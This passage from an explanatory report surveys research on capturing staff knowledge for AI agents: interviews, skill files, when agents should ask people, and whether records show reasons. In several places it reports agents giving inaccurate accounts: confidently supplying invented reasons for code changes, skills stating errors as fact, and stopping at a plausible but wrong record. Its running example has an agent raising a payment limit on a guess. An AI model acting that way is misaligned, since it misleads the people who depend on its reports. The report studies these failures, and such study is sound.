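The study collected no full transcripts to check the summaries against. An inaccurate summary would matter more in a company, where an agent might act on it. The study also had no interviews by humans for comparison and counted only people who finished. Participants used their own ChatGPT accounts and were told not to mention anything confidential, but a company would want to keep information such as the reason for a retry limit confidential. It would need an interviewer on a system it controls, and some staff might still refuse to take part.

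### Turning what experts say into instructions

Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, kept human interviewers and concentrated on how to use the answers. They worked at Siemens, where users of a simulation program relied on a few experts to help them chart their results. They interviewed two experts, one in the program and one in data visualisation, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and asked them to describe their usual process and discuss example tasks.

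The first expert mostly gave clear instructions, which the researchers turned into program code. For example, users should first check whether a simulation has converged, meaning that its results have settled, because otherwise the study isn't finished. The second expert gave guidelines that needed more judgment, such as putting readability ahead of decoration, and these went into the language model's instructions. Early tests showed that the system needed both, because code alone produced charts with little insight and the language model alone produced charts that didn't suit the field.

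On five test scenarios, the finished agent's output scored an average of 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a language model with only retrieval scored 0.85. The difference is large, but the evaluation was small, and the agent had other additions besides the experts' rules, so it is hard to tell how much the interviews contributed. The case was also favourable, because Ulan uulu and colleagues say that the experts stated clear rules which the team could implement directly. So, although much of this knowledge was unrecorded, only some of it was tacit.

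KUPAS MASTER, which Shanghai Kupas Technology developed with Tongji University, automates more of the work. Its designers drew on the critical decision method. The software breaks down each case in interviews and work records into its context, the cues the worker noticed, the judgment, the action, the limits on when that action applies, and the outcome. It then turns the cases into rules, prohibitions, good practices, bad examples, unusual cases and step-by-step skills for agents.

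The developers tested it on 177 questions based on the work of 20 practitioners in fields from accounting to emergency management. They compared the same language model on its own, with retrieval from the original material, and with the distilled material.

| What the agent could use | Score out of 100 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 70.63 | 16.2 |
| Retrieval from the original material | 79.75 | 34.0 |
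| Distilled rules, cases and skills | 89.58 | 57.1 |

The distilled material scored higher than plain retrieval for all 20 practitioners. But the company that sells the system ran the test, and a language model scored the answers. It may have given higher scores to longer or more neatly organised answers, whether or not they were more correct. People had also checked very little of the material, verifying only nine of the 818 candidate items in the review records for eight of the practitioners.

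Both versions drew on the same sources, so the gain from 79.75 to 89.58 came from organising the knowledge. It doesn't show whether that knowledge came from interviews or files. The results for one practitioner, who mediates disputes over workplace injuries, give a better idea of what interviews add, because this person supplied only two interview files. The software made 167 items from them. On eight questions, the base model scored 73.34, retrieval from the interviews 80.80 and the distilled version 90.58.

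One question was whether a traffic accident during a detour to collect a child after work could count as a workplace injury. The base model gave a general framework. The distilled version added that a mediator can't formally decide this, and listed which evidence to gather and which disputed points to take first. Mediators would care about that limit on their role, which a general account of the law could easily leave out.

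### Whether written guidance helps agents

Interviewing staff and writing down what they know is worthwhile only if agents do better work with the result. Companies now often store such guidance as agent skills, which may include scripts and templates as well as instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight areas, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Contributors wrote the skills from existing expertise, and the organisers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Each task had an automatic test of success.

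Li and colleagues ran every task with and without skills on 18 configurations, each pairing a language model with the software that runs it as an agent. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, probably because models already know a lot about programming from their training. They had dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on a company's own work will probably be smaller.

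The longest guidance helped least. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points, standard-length ones by 21.5, detailed ones by 14.5, and comprehensive documentation by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one to three. A transcript of a two-hour interview would therefore make a poor skill, and somebody has to decide which few sentences an agent needs.

Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, and others replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself. Li and colleagues trace these failures to skills that gave one "correct" procedure without saying when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. What-if questions are a good way to learn when a procedure applies, which experts may not think to mention.

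On three configurations, agents that had to write their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills, while skills from people raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some of the skills the agents wrote presented errors as fact, the agents never used some others, and writing them took effort away from the task. This seems to favour getting the content from people who know the work.

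However, agents may not need an expert when they can practise a task and find out whether they succeeded. In the more recent *Skill∞* (2026), a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, against 56.4% with human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills. But the payment company can't let an agent practise on its partner bank, because every failed attempt might freeze real accounts.

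The agent also has to find the right skill. In most of these tests, agents were given the relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the benefit fell substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load or search for them in a collection of 34,000. A company that interviews hundreds of employees would have the same problem, so it helps to attach each note to the setting it concerns.

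Results for software projects are less encouraging. Many projects now include an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md, which describes the code and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that had such files, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that did not. It compared the agents' performance with no file, with a file written by a language model and, where one existed, with the developers' own file.

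Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Machine-written files lowered it by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others, but neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. Both kinds raised the cost of the agents' work, by 20% to 23% for machine-written files and up to 19% for developers' files.

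The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. Most files contained an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant parts sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent couldn't get from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

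The note about the bank fits that description, but a study like this one might not detect its value. The study counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, and a payment system with a limit of three could pass every test and still get customers' accounts frozen. It also used only projects in Python, which models know well. An instruction file may help more in a private system that no model has seen, as Meta argues about its own guides.

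Other research on these files has had mixed results. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites a study in which the files cut agents' running time by 28% and the amount of text processed by 16%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared supplying the whole file at the start with pointing the agent to relevant pages, because how an agent receives guidance may matter as much as its content. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists Khatri's study and that of Gloaguen and colleagues among the null or conflicting results.

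Bakal also reports that Yahoo, where he works, introduced 87 skills containing its own institutional knowledge. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 67 engineers estimated that they were saving 2.6 hours a week on average. The survey doesn't show whether the agents made fewer mistakes. But unlike the benchmarks, it concerns guidance about one company's private ways of working, which is what interviews with staff would mostly produce.

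## The case for asking staff when the need arises

An organisation can also leave knowledge with the people who have it and let agents ask for it. One advantage is that staff only have to explain what a task turns out to depend on, which wastes less effort than interviewing them in advance.

A question from a real task is also specific. The payment engineer might not mention the retry limit in a general interview, but would almost certainly remember the bank if asked "Can we raise the limit from two to three?" Interview research supports this indirectly, since the neonatal nurses could name specific signs once they talked about particular babies. But those were long interviews with a skilled interviewer, so they don't show that a short message from an agent would work as well.

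The answer is also more likely to be current than a written note. The bank may have dropped its rule since the note was written, and the engineer could find out with a phone call. The engineer can also respond to what the agent is trying to do, for example by suggesting a third attempt at every bank except this one. Staff whose knowledge is tacit can judge the case without having to explain their judgment.

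### Answer Garden

The idea of combining stored answers with questions to experts is older than language models. Ackerman and Malone (1990), in *Answer garden*, proposed a tool that works like this:

1. A user looks for a stored answer, usually by following a branching series of diagnostic questions.
2. If the answer is missing or incomplete, the user types a question, and the software forwards it to a suitable expert.
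3. The expert replies by email.
4. If others are likely to ask the same thing, the expert adds the question and the reply to the stored answers.

The collection therefore grows where people need it, and experts have a reason to contribute, because a stored answer saves them from answering the same question again.

*Augmenting the Organizational Memory* (Ackerman, 1994) tested the tool with a research group at MIT and a programming class at Harvard, most of whose students were working software engineers. Its answers covered the X Window System, software for building graphical interfaces. Of 59 potential users, 35 used the tool, in 194 sessions. They sent questions in 53% of the sessions, mostly because the collection began with only about 225 answers on a subject with thousands of possible questions.

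Users were satisfied if they got a correct answer quickly, whether it came from the collection or from a person. They also liked finding out quickly when the collection had no answer, so that they could ask someone. But about a third complained that the material was too general or too specific, or the explanations too simple or too advanced. Four of the seven experts wrote long, formal replies that covered many special cases. Several of them saw a reply as a public "badge" of their competence. An agent can handle a long reply more easily than a busy programmer can, but writing one still takes the expert's time.

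The tool sent questions to the experts without the user's name. Earlier research had found that engineers often avoided asking the best-informed colleague, because asking meant admitting ignorance and owing a favour. Ackerman came to think that this reluctance was also useful. It leads people to try colleagues at their own level first, who are more likely to explain things in a way they can follow, and it keeps simple questions away from the top experts. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, so it will not hold back in this way unless somebody designs a limit.

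The tool did not succeed everywhere. Ackerman (1993), in *Definitional and Contextual Issues in Organizational and Group Memories*, followed six organisations that used the tool or tried to, and only one put it into successful, extensive use. The others built all or part of a collection. He argues that such systems are likely to fail if people must do work at the start, such as indexing material, without a clear benefit later. He also expects organisations to care most about recent knowledge, because it is easier to interpret. One system administrator said his group rarely needed to look back more than four months, whereas the payment company would have needed to look back a year.

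### Whether to search or ask

Answer Garden left users to decide when to stop searching and ask. An agent needs a rule for this, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives one mathematically. In its example, a manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders or may be known only to the manager.

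The model divides time into periods. In each period an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while the question is pending. If a search succeeds before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete when the agent has the missing information and has finished all its other work.

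There are four costs:

- *w* for each period that a task remains unfinished
- *c* for each search
- *κ* for each question sent, which stands for the interruption
- *η* for each answer, which stands for the manager's time

The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total.

The answer is in the records with probability *p*. If it is there, each search finds it with probability *α*. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

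*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

The bottom line adds up the two ways in which *k* searches can all fail. Either the answer isn't in the records, which has probability 1 − *p*, or it is there and every search missed it. The top line is the probability that the answer is there, that *k* searches missed it and that the next one finds it. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the numbers are:

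| Failed searches | Probability that the answer is in the records | Probability that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there at all, so at some point another search isn't worth its cost.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs only two thresholds, both of which count failed searches. One determines when it should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching after it has asked. While the question is pending and the manager is away, another search is worthwhile if

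*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

A successful search saves the manager's time, *η*, and the wait for the manager, which lasts 1/*a* periods on average and costs *w* per period. Suppose *w* and *η* are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time (*a* = 0.5). A successful search then saves 3 in total, so the agent should keep searching while the chance of success is above about 0.033. In the table, it stops after five failures.

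When the agent should ask depends heavily on how much of a burden an interruption is. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When *κ* is 60, a low-effort search is worthwhile even if it has only a 2% chance of avoiding the question.

### Agents with other work to do

Wang and colleagues show that having plenty of other work can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, even though it could keep busy while it looks for the answer. In their example, one search settles whether the answer is in the records, and the probability that it is there is 0.5. The interruption, the manager's answer and each period of delay cost 1 each, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is again available half the time. The expected total costs are as follows.

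| The agent's situation | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work can only wait after asking, so it may as well search first. If it has other work, it can do that while the manager answers, whereas searching would delay it. In the purchasing example, an agent that still has to calculate the full cost of each supplier's offer should ask about delivery times straight away and do the calculation while it waits.

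Asking at once is better here only because the agent can search while the manager is away and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If the agent had to give up the search to send a question, asking at once would cost 4.00, and the agent should search first.

The policy lowers the total by only 0.05, while raising the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. If an interruption were weighted at slightly more than 1.1, instead of 1, the agent should search first. So a company that wants to use this advice needs a fairly good idea of how much of a burden interruptions are to its staff. Wang and colleagues also conclude that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

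### Several agents with questions for one person

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets one person run several agents at once. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drew Johnston and others of how people use it. The study describes people following several agents in separate threads and stepping in to clarify, review or correct. In one example, an agent building a daily sales report needs to be told which time zone defines a business day, while another, working on an online checkout, needs to be told whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped, and the same person has to answer both questions.

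Wang and colleagues prove that answering the highest-scoring question first does not always give the best order, however the score combines each question's urgency with the chance of finding the answer in the records. In their counterexample, the manager is always available and three agents have questions.

| Agent | Cost of a period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
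| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first, which gives an expected total of 6.100, against 6.135 for answering B first. A's task is urgent, and making B wait does little harm. When C joins them, the manager should answer B first, for a total of 7.360 against 7.650. Answering A first would very probably leave two agents that still need the manager. If the manager answers B first, A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, and the manager can go on to C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score calculated for each agent separately can't produce both orders.

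Calculating the best plan for a whole group takes too long once there are more than a few agents, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly for each agent alone and for each pair. They define the pairwise price of shared attention as the extra cost when two agents share one manager instead of having one each. Suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for a manager who is available half the time, and each period of delay costs 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The less urgent agent goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

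Their method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, estimates future cost by adding up the costs for single agents and the prices for all pairs. In each period it chooses the combination of searching, working and asking with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Once no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice that of the best possible plan.

### Results on synthetic cases and with language models

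Wang and colleagues compared this policy with simpler rules on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. The table shows how far each rule's cost exceeded the lowest possible.

| Rule | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent considers only its own task | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
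| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Always asking the most urgent question led to a cost only 6.3% above the lowest when the manager was always available, but 60.1% above it when the manager was available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did badly when the manager was always available, because it delayed questions the manager could have answered immediately.

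Most of the benefit came from having each agent weigh searching against asking. Coordinating the agents saved only another 1.1% on average in these small groups, but 12.1% with 48 tasks, as more agents competed for the same person's time. For a manager with three or four agents, it may be enough to give each one a sensible rule for when to search and when to ask.

In a second test, language model agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the tasks. Each had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the time limit. A search produced six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts and replaced versions. The agents got all 640 supplier choices right, recognised the time limit in all 91 searches that turned it up, and rejected all 276 sets of documents without it.

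Coordination made a clear difference only when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. In that case, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than letting each agent consider only its own task, and it sent 3.0 questions per group of four tasks instead of 4.0. The average saving was close to the model's prediction of 9.4%, though savings varied widely across the ten groups tested. The policy made all the decisions about when to search or ask, and a script played the manager. The test therefore shows that agents can carry out such a plan, but not that they would recognise a gap in their knowledge without help.

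### If the answers or the estimates are wrong

In the model, every answer is correct, whether it comes from a search or a person. In a real company, a search may turn up a policy that has since been replaced, and the person asked may misremember or not know. In the payment example, the manager who gave the agent its task doesn't know why the limit is two, so the agent would also have to work out whom to ask. The model also doesn't include the option to guess and carry on, which is what the payment agent did.

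Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for wrong answers and for guessing. The helper in this model is a stronger language model, but the same arithmetic works for a person. Suppose the agent has finished its reasoning and believes it is right with probability *b*. The helper is right with probability *q*, asking costs *γ*, and a mistake costs *L*. The agent should ask if

*b* < *q* − *γ*/*L*

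Suppose the payment agent is 95% sure that a higher limit is harmless, the engineer would be right 99% of the time, and interrupting the engineer with a question does 1 unit of harm. Asking lowers the chance of a mistake by four percentage points, so the agent should ask if a mistake would do more than 25 units of harm. Freezing customers' accounts surely does far more harm than that, so the agent should ask even though it is fairly sure.

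But if the agent is 99.9% sure, it is more confident in itself than in the engineer, so under the formula it should not ask, however serious a mistake would be. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a bad policy depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its real chance of success, and identifies "confidently wrong" predictions as the main danger. Better rules for asking therefore won't help much if the agent is overconfident.

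The search-or-ask model also assumes that the agent has accurate values for *p*, *α* and *a*. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the estimates are wrong, for example when the agent's estimate of the chance that the records contain the answer is half the true value. The average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%. The worst single case reached 10.26%, when the estimate of how often the manager was available was too low. The errors tested were moderate, though, and a company that has just started using agents may have little basis for any estimate of how often its records contain what they need.

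Another assumption is that searches succeed or fail independently. If an agent keeps using a word that its colleagues don't use, every search will fail for the same reason, so a second failure reveals less than the formula implies. An agent should therefore change its search terms before it concludes that the records have no answer.

In the model, each answer serves a single task, which understates the benefit of asking. In Answer Garden, the expert could store an answer for everyone to use. If the engineer's explanation is recorded next to the retry limit, later agents can read it instead of interrupting the engineer again.

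### What questions cost the people who answer them

The costs of interruption in the search-or-ask model are assumptions. In the 864 synthetic cases, sending a question cost 0.1 and delaying a task by one period cost between 0.5 and 4, so an interruption cost at most a fifth as much as a one-period delay. That may be too low for an engineer who loses their train of thought. The model also adds everyone's costs together, but in practice one team may benefit from an answer while somebody in another team is interrupted.

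In Ackerman's field study, Ackerman and two colleagues took the first turn at answering, so no outside expert got more than two questions a week. None of the experts complained about the time it took. Even so, five of the seven had feared at the start that questions would overwhelm them, and the experts insisted on a right to refuse when they were busy. Some used this right for almost half of the study. Some users also hesitated to bother people whose work seemed more important than theirs.

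AI agents can ask staff far more often than 35 programmers did. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. It describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents can produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input.

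That figure probably includes waiting for a new instruction or an approval, as well as for an answer to a question, so it doesn't show how often agents lack knowledge that staff have. A waiting agent isn't necessarily a loss, either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The burden on staff is easier to see. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents ("meta-work") rose from 10% to 22%, and it is 29% among the company's infrastructure staff.

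Employees have responded partly by building more automation, including an agent that triages other agents' requests, because the requests don't reliably show how urgent they are. According to Hochstein, one engineer compared the agents to children who sound just as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding from a cut finger. Hochstein connects this with a 2004 paper by Gary Klein, who developed the critical decision method, and four other researchers. They argued that automated systems need a model of what the people around them are doing and intend to do, and that without one an agent can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile.

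A person can't read everything the agents produce to catch the important questions either. At Anthropic, one person would need 424 hours to read a week's output from the agents in engineering and research, and a week has only 168 hours.

Companies can also adjust how readily their agents ask. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can change its customer-service agents' escalation rules when it is short of staff. A rule that lets through only urgent questions would probably hold back the one about the retry limit. Nobody needs that answer today, and the agent could do other work until the engineer is free, but it shouldn't raise the limit in the meantime.

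## Whether the records show what is relied on and why

If the records gave the reason for the retry limit, the agent could find it without interrupting the engineer, and nobody would need to interview the engineer in advance. But critics of relying on records argue that staff often rely on something different from what the records show, such as a discount that somebody promised on the phone. They add that even accurate records tend to show what people decided but not why.

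### When the obvious record is wrong

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when the record that seems to hold the answer is misleading. They work for Eon, which built the benchmark. The benchmark generates an imaginary company and gives agents access to its data through simulated versions of common business applications. The imaginary company in this test sells financial technology and has 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, about 3,500 recorded calls and nearly 2,400 documents. Ordinary code writes all the data and calculates the correct answers, so no language model can introduce errors.

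For some of the questions, every rule the agent needs is in the question or a company document. One example is what percentage of customers in each size class have an open urgent ticket. When agents could run code, the four strongest of six models answered 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly. Without code, GPT-6 Astra answered only 8 correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1, probably because they had to read and add up the records themselves. So a strong agent can now answer most questions about a company's data if it has clear rules and the right tools.

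Another eight questions depend on hidden facts, which no document states but which can be inferred from other data. In one, the sales system shows "timing" as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, because the salesperson had to choose from a fixed list, but the customer blames an outage on a recorded call.

A second example asks what discount the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics for poor service. An agent has to work through three systems:

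1. The sales system holds Dovewood's only contract, which runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024. The field for the discount contains 0.
2. One of Dovewood's 23 recorded calls, from 22 August 2024, ends with a promise. The salesperson offers five percentage points for every calendar month of the contract in which Dovewood opened an urgent ticket, up to a maximum of 15, starting from the first such month. She admits that this is "not in the contract paperwork yet".
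3. The support system holds eleven tickets from Dovewood. Four are urgent, and they date from 6 December 2023 and from 1 March, 31 May and 18 September 2024.
4. Four months at five points each would make 20%, so the maximum of 15% applies. From December 2023 to September 2024, when the contract ends, is 10 months.

The correct answer is therefore 15% from December 2023 for 10 months, and an agent has to get all three values right. An agent that relies on the contract will answer that the company owes nothing.

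Gruenbaum and colleagues ran each of the six models in two agent programs, only one of which could run code. Each of the 12 resulting agents tried every question three times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, getting 18 of 24 runs right without code and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra got 13 without code and 12 with it, and no other model got more than 6. An agent that can run code can easily read thousands of records, but it still has to work out which of them the company relies on.

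| What the question asks | What reveals the answer | Correct runs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left a customer's company | A remark on a call | 21 |
| Why a customer dropped an extra purchase | A remark on a call | 13 |
| What discount a customer should get | A remark on a call | 10 |
| Which planned feature a lost sale was waiting for | A remark on a call | 10 |
| What sales one salesperson has committed to today | An old report, from which the agent must work out the method | 12 |
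| Which of two conflicting amounts the forecast uses | A field that names the system to trust | 7 |
| Which renewal offer a customer signed | The date until which each offer was valid | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most open work on the roadmap | The date on which one of two projects stopped changing | 0 |

In the two hardest questions, nothing names the right record. The file store contains several offers to renew one customer's contract, for example, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. The 12 agents answered these two questions correctly once in 72 runs. (The paper's abstract gives 84 runs, but 12 agents making three attempts at two questions comes to 72.)

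The agents running the two best models made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any of the others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think this fits an agent that reads the record the question seems to be about, finds a plausible value and stops.

The test used only one company, and with 24 runs per agent, most of the differences between agents could be due to chance. Nobody has measured how well people would do with the same systems, and a question that no agent answers in 36 attempts may be unclear. But the calls are probably easier to use than real ones, where a salesperson would rarely state a complete rule in one sentence.

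The benchmark differs most from a real company in that an agent could in principle work out every hidden fact. Before asking a question, the software recalculates the answer from the data that agents can see, and drops the question if it can't. There is no such guarantee in a real company, where searching won't turn up the bank's rule if the payment engineer never mentioned it in writing.

Even the promise to Dovewood might not settle the matter in a real company. Finance might refuse any discount that isn't in the contract, or might always honour what this salesperson promises. The staff would know which, but may never have had a reason to write it down.

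### Attempts to record reasons

People have proposed ways to write down design rationale for more than fifty years. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described issue-based information systems, in which a group records each question as an "issue", the possible answers as "positions", and the arguments for and against each position. In the payment company, the issue would be how many times to try a payment. The positions might be three times, twice, or twice for this bank only. One argument against three tries is that the bank freezes accounts, and one against a separate limit for the bank is that it takes longer to build.

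Some software teams keep architecture decision records, which Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each is a short text file, usually kept with the code, that describes the situation, the decision and its consequences. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study by Buchgeher and colleagues of more than 900 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About half of the projects had fewer than five records, which suggests that many teams try the practice and give it up. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), the same study found that use was low but steadily rising.

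*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier survey of why developers don't record the reasons for their decisions. Some didn't know about the practice, some had no time or budget, and some had no suitable tool. The person who writes the record also rarely benefits from it, since they already know the reason. Ackerman expected organisational memories to fail under these conditions.

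Decision records may also miss the decisions that matter to an agent. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, points out that they explain large choices, such as which database to use, but not why one module retries a failed operation in a certain way. Small choices like this are far more common, and the reasons for them are lost most often. Even a payment company that kept careful decision records would probably not have written one for changing a three to a two. A decision record is also a separate file, which somebody has to update when the code changes.

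### How often the code's history gives a reason

Most of the reasons that staff do write down are in their everyday work records. Programmers save each change to the code as a "commit" with a short message, and many discuss it beforehand in a bug report or a "pull request", which proposes the change to colleagues. For *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read all the records of this kind they could link to 63 commits in five well-known open-source projects, and labelled each sentence that gave part of the reason for a change.

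| Part of the rationale | Commits for which somebody had written it down, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Goal: what the change was meant to achieve | 61 |
| Need: why it was necessary | 34 |
| Alternatives: options that people discussed but did not use | 9 |
| Selected alternative: the option that people discussed and then used | 4 |
| Side effects | 2 |
| Constraints | 0 |

"Lower retry limit" states a goal. The need behind it is that the bank freezes accounts, and needs were missing for almost half of the commits. Setting a separate limit for that bank is an alternative, and people recorded alternatives for only one commit in seven. An agent looking for a safe way to reduce failed payments would find the alternative most useful.

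People who stated a need usually did so outside the commit message. Only 10 messages gave one, so an agent that reads just the messages will miss most of the reasons. In bug reports that contained some rationale, on average only about a fifth of the sentences discussed it. The study left out chat and mailing lists, which may have held more rationale. But it also excluded very large changes and bundles of unrelated ones, to focus on commits likely to have a clear reason. Open-source contributors often work far apart and have to explain themselves in writing, so colleagues who share an office may well record less.

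Projects differ a lot in how developers record their reasons. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) examines part of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers expect each other to explain their reasons. Commit messages there are usually five to ten sentences long. In 404 messages about the component that stops programs when a computer runs out of memory, 774 of 2,234 sentences contained both a decision and a reason for it. A program that looked for grammatical signs of cause, purpose or manner found only 41% of those sentences, because the writers had often left the connection between decision and reason implicit.

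### Recorded reasons and plausible ones

When the records contain no reason, a language model can still supply one. Zhou, Li and colleagues gave five models 100 software design decisions from online discussions and asked for the reasons behind them. Only about 27% of the models' reasons matched those that human experts gave in the discussions. Evaluators judged most of the others helpful and only 2% to 3% potentially misleading. The models were GPT-4 and others from the same time or earlier, so a current model would probably give better reasons.

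But a good argument for a decision may not be the reason somebody made it. Suppose the payment agent explains the limit of two attempts by saying that each one costs a processing fee. This is sensible, and the limit may even save the company money. A manager who reads the explanation will compare the fees with the revenue from a third attempt, decide that the revenue is greater, and raise the limit. If the agent had given no explanation, the manager might have asked somebody why the limit was two.

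More searching doesn't necessarily help. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about code, describes an agent that tried to explain why a program handles one category of operations before the others. It kept changing its search terms for more than five minutes but never found the code that sets the order. In another case, an agent proposed a design that would have worked but differed from the one in the reference answer. The code could not have shown which of several valid designs the developers preferred.

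Under the stricter test in *Build-and-Find* (2026), an agent that claims to know which design choice somebody made must cite evidence that distinguishes that choice from plausible alternatives. The same test works for the reasons behind a choice. The ticket reading "lower retry limit" would look the same whether the engineer was worried about fees, server load or the bank, so it supports none of these explanations. The bank's notices, each dated a few minutes after a third attempt, would support only the explanation that the engineer was worried about the bank.

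Models also misread reasons that people did write down. Sun, Saha and colleagues built Argus, a tool that picks out the sentences giving a change's goal, need or alternatives and then summarises them. On 50 commits it found 93% of the relevant sentences, but only about half of what it picked out was relevant. As a result, it described a need for nine commits and alternatives for another nine where human readers had found none. For one commit that only tidied up the code, Argus gave an unrelated complaint about missing log messages as the motive.

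Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, made more of these mistakes than the older o4-mini when given the same instructions. Instructions written for each model reduced the mistakes, but neither newer model beat o4-mini overall. Sun, Saha and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger reasoning may read too much into the surrounding text. Twelve programmers found the summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, but a reader who doesn't know a change's history would struggle to notice an invented reason.

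### Faults in tickets and incident reports

Companies write tickets to get work done and incident reports to close an investigation. Neither is written mainly for a later reader who knows nothing about the case, which leads to several well-known faults.

Many tickets say little about how somebody solved the problem. If a colleague raised the retry limit and customers complained, the ticket might end with "reverted, working again". That note is enough for the customer and for the statistics on closed tickets, but it omits the bank, the phone calls and whatever the engineer tried first. Forms can make this worse. The salesperson in Era by Eon had to select a reason from a list that may not have included an outage.

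Incident reports tend to name a single cause. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, argued in a 1998 essay, *How Complex Systems Fail*, that this is a mistake, because a serious failure needs several faults to occur together. A report on the frozen accounts might give "incorrect configuration" as the cause, but the accounts also froze because the original ticket gave no reason, nobody had told the new team about the bank, and managers were pressing for fewer failed payments. Systems such as RCACopilot learn from one category of cause per incident, so they can't learn about the other faults from that label.

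The people who write the reports may also have reasons to be vague. An engineer who expects punishment will probably write that "the limit changed", without saying who changed it or why. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends "blameless" reports, which describe what people did and knew without accusing them, because people who fear punishment tend to hide problems. But a blameless report can still leave out who dealt with the bank, which an agent needs to know.

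Reports go out of date. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, agents were fairly good at identifying when a newer document replaced an older one, but they can do this only if somebody has written the newer document.

These faults do less harm when an agent uses a report as a source of ideas to test, as Meta's Diviner does. If a report attributes a failure to the configuration, the agent can check whether changing the configuration stops the failure. It has no similar way to check a person's motive or a promise.

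### Documents the agent may not open

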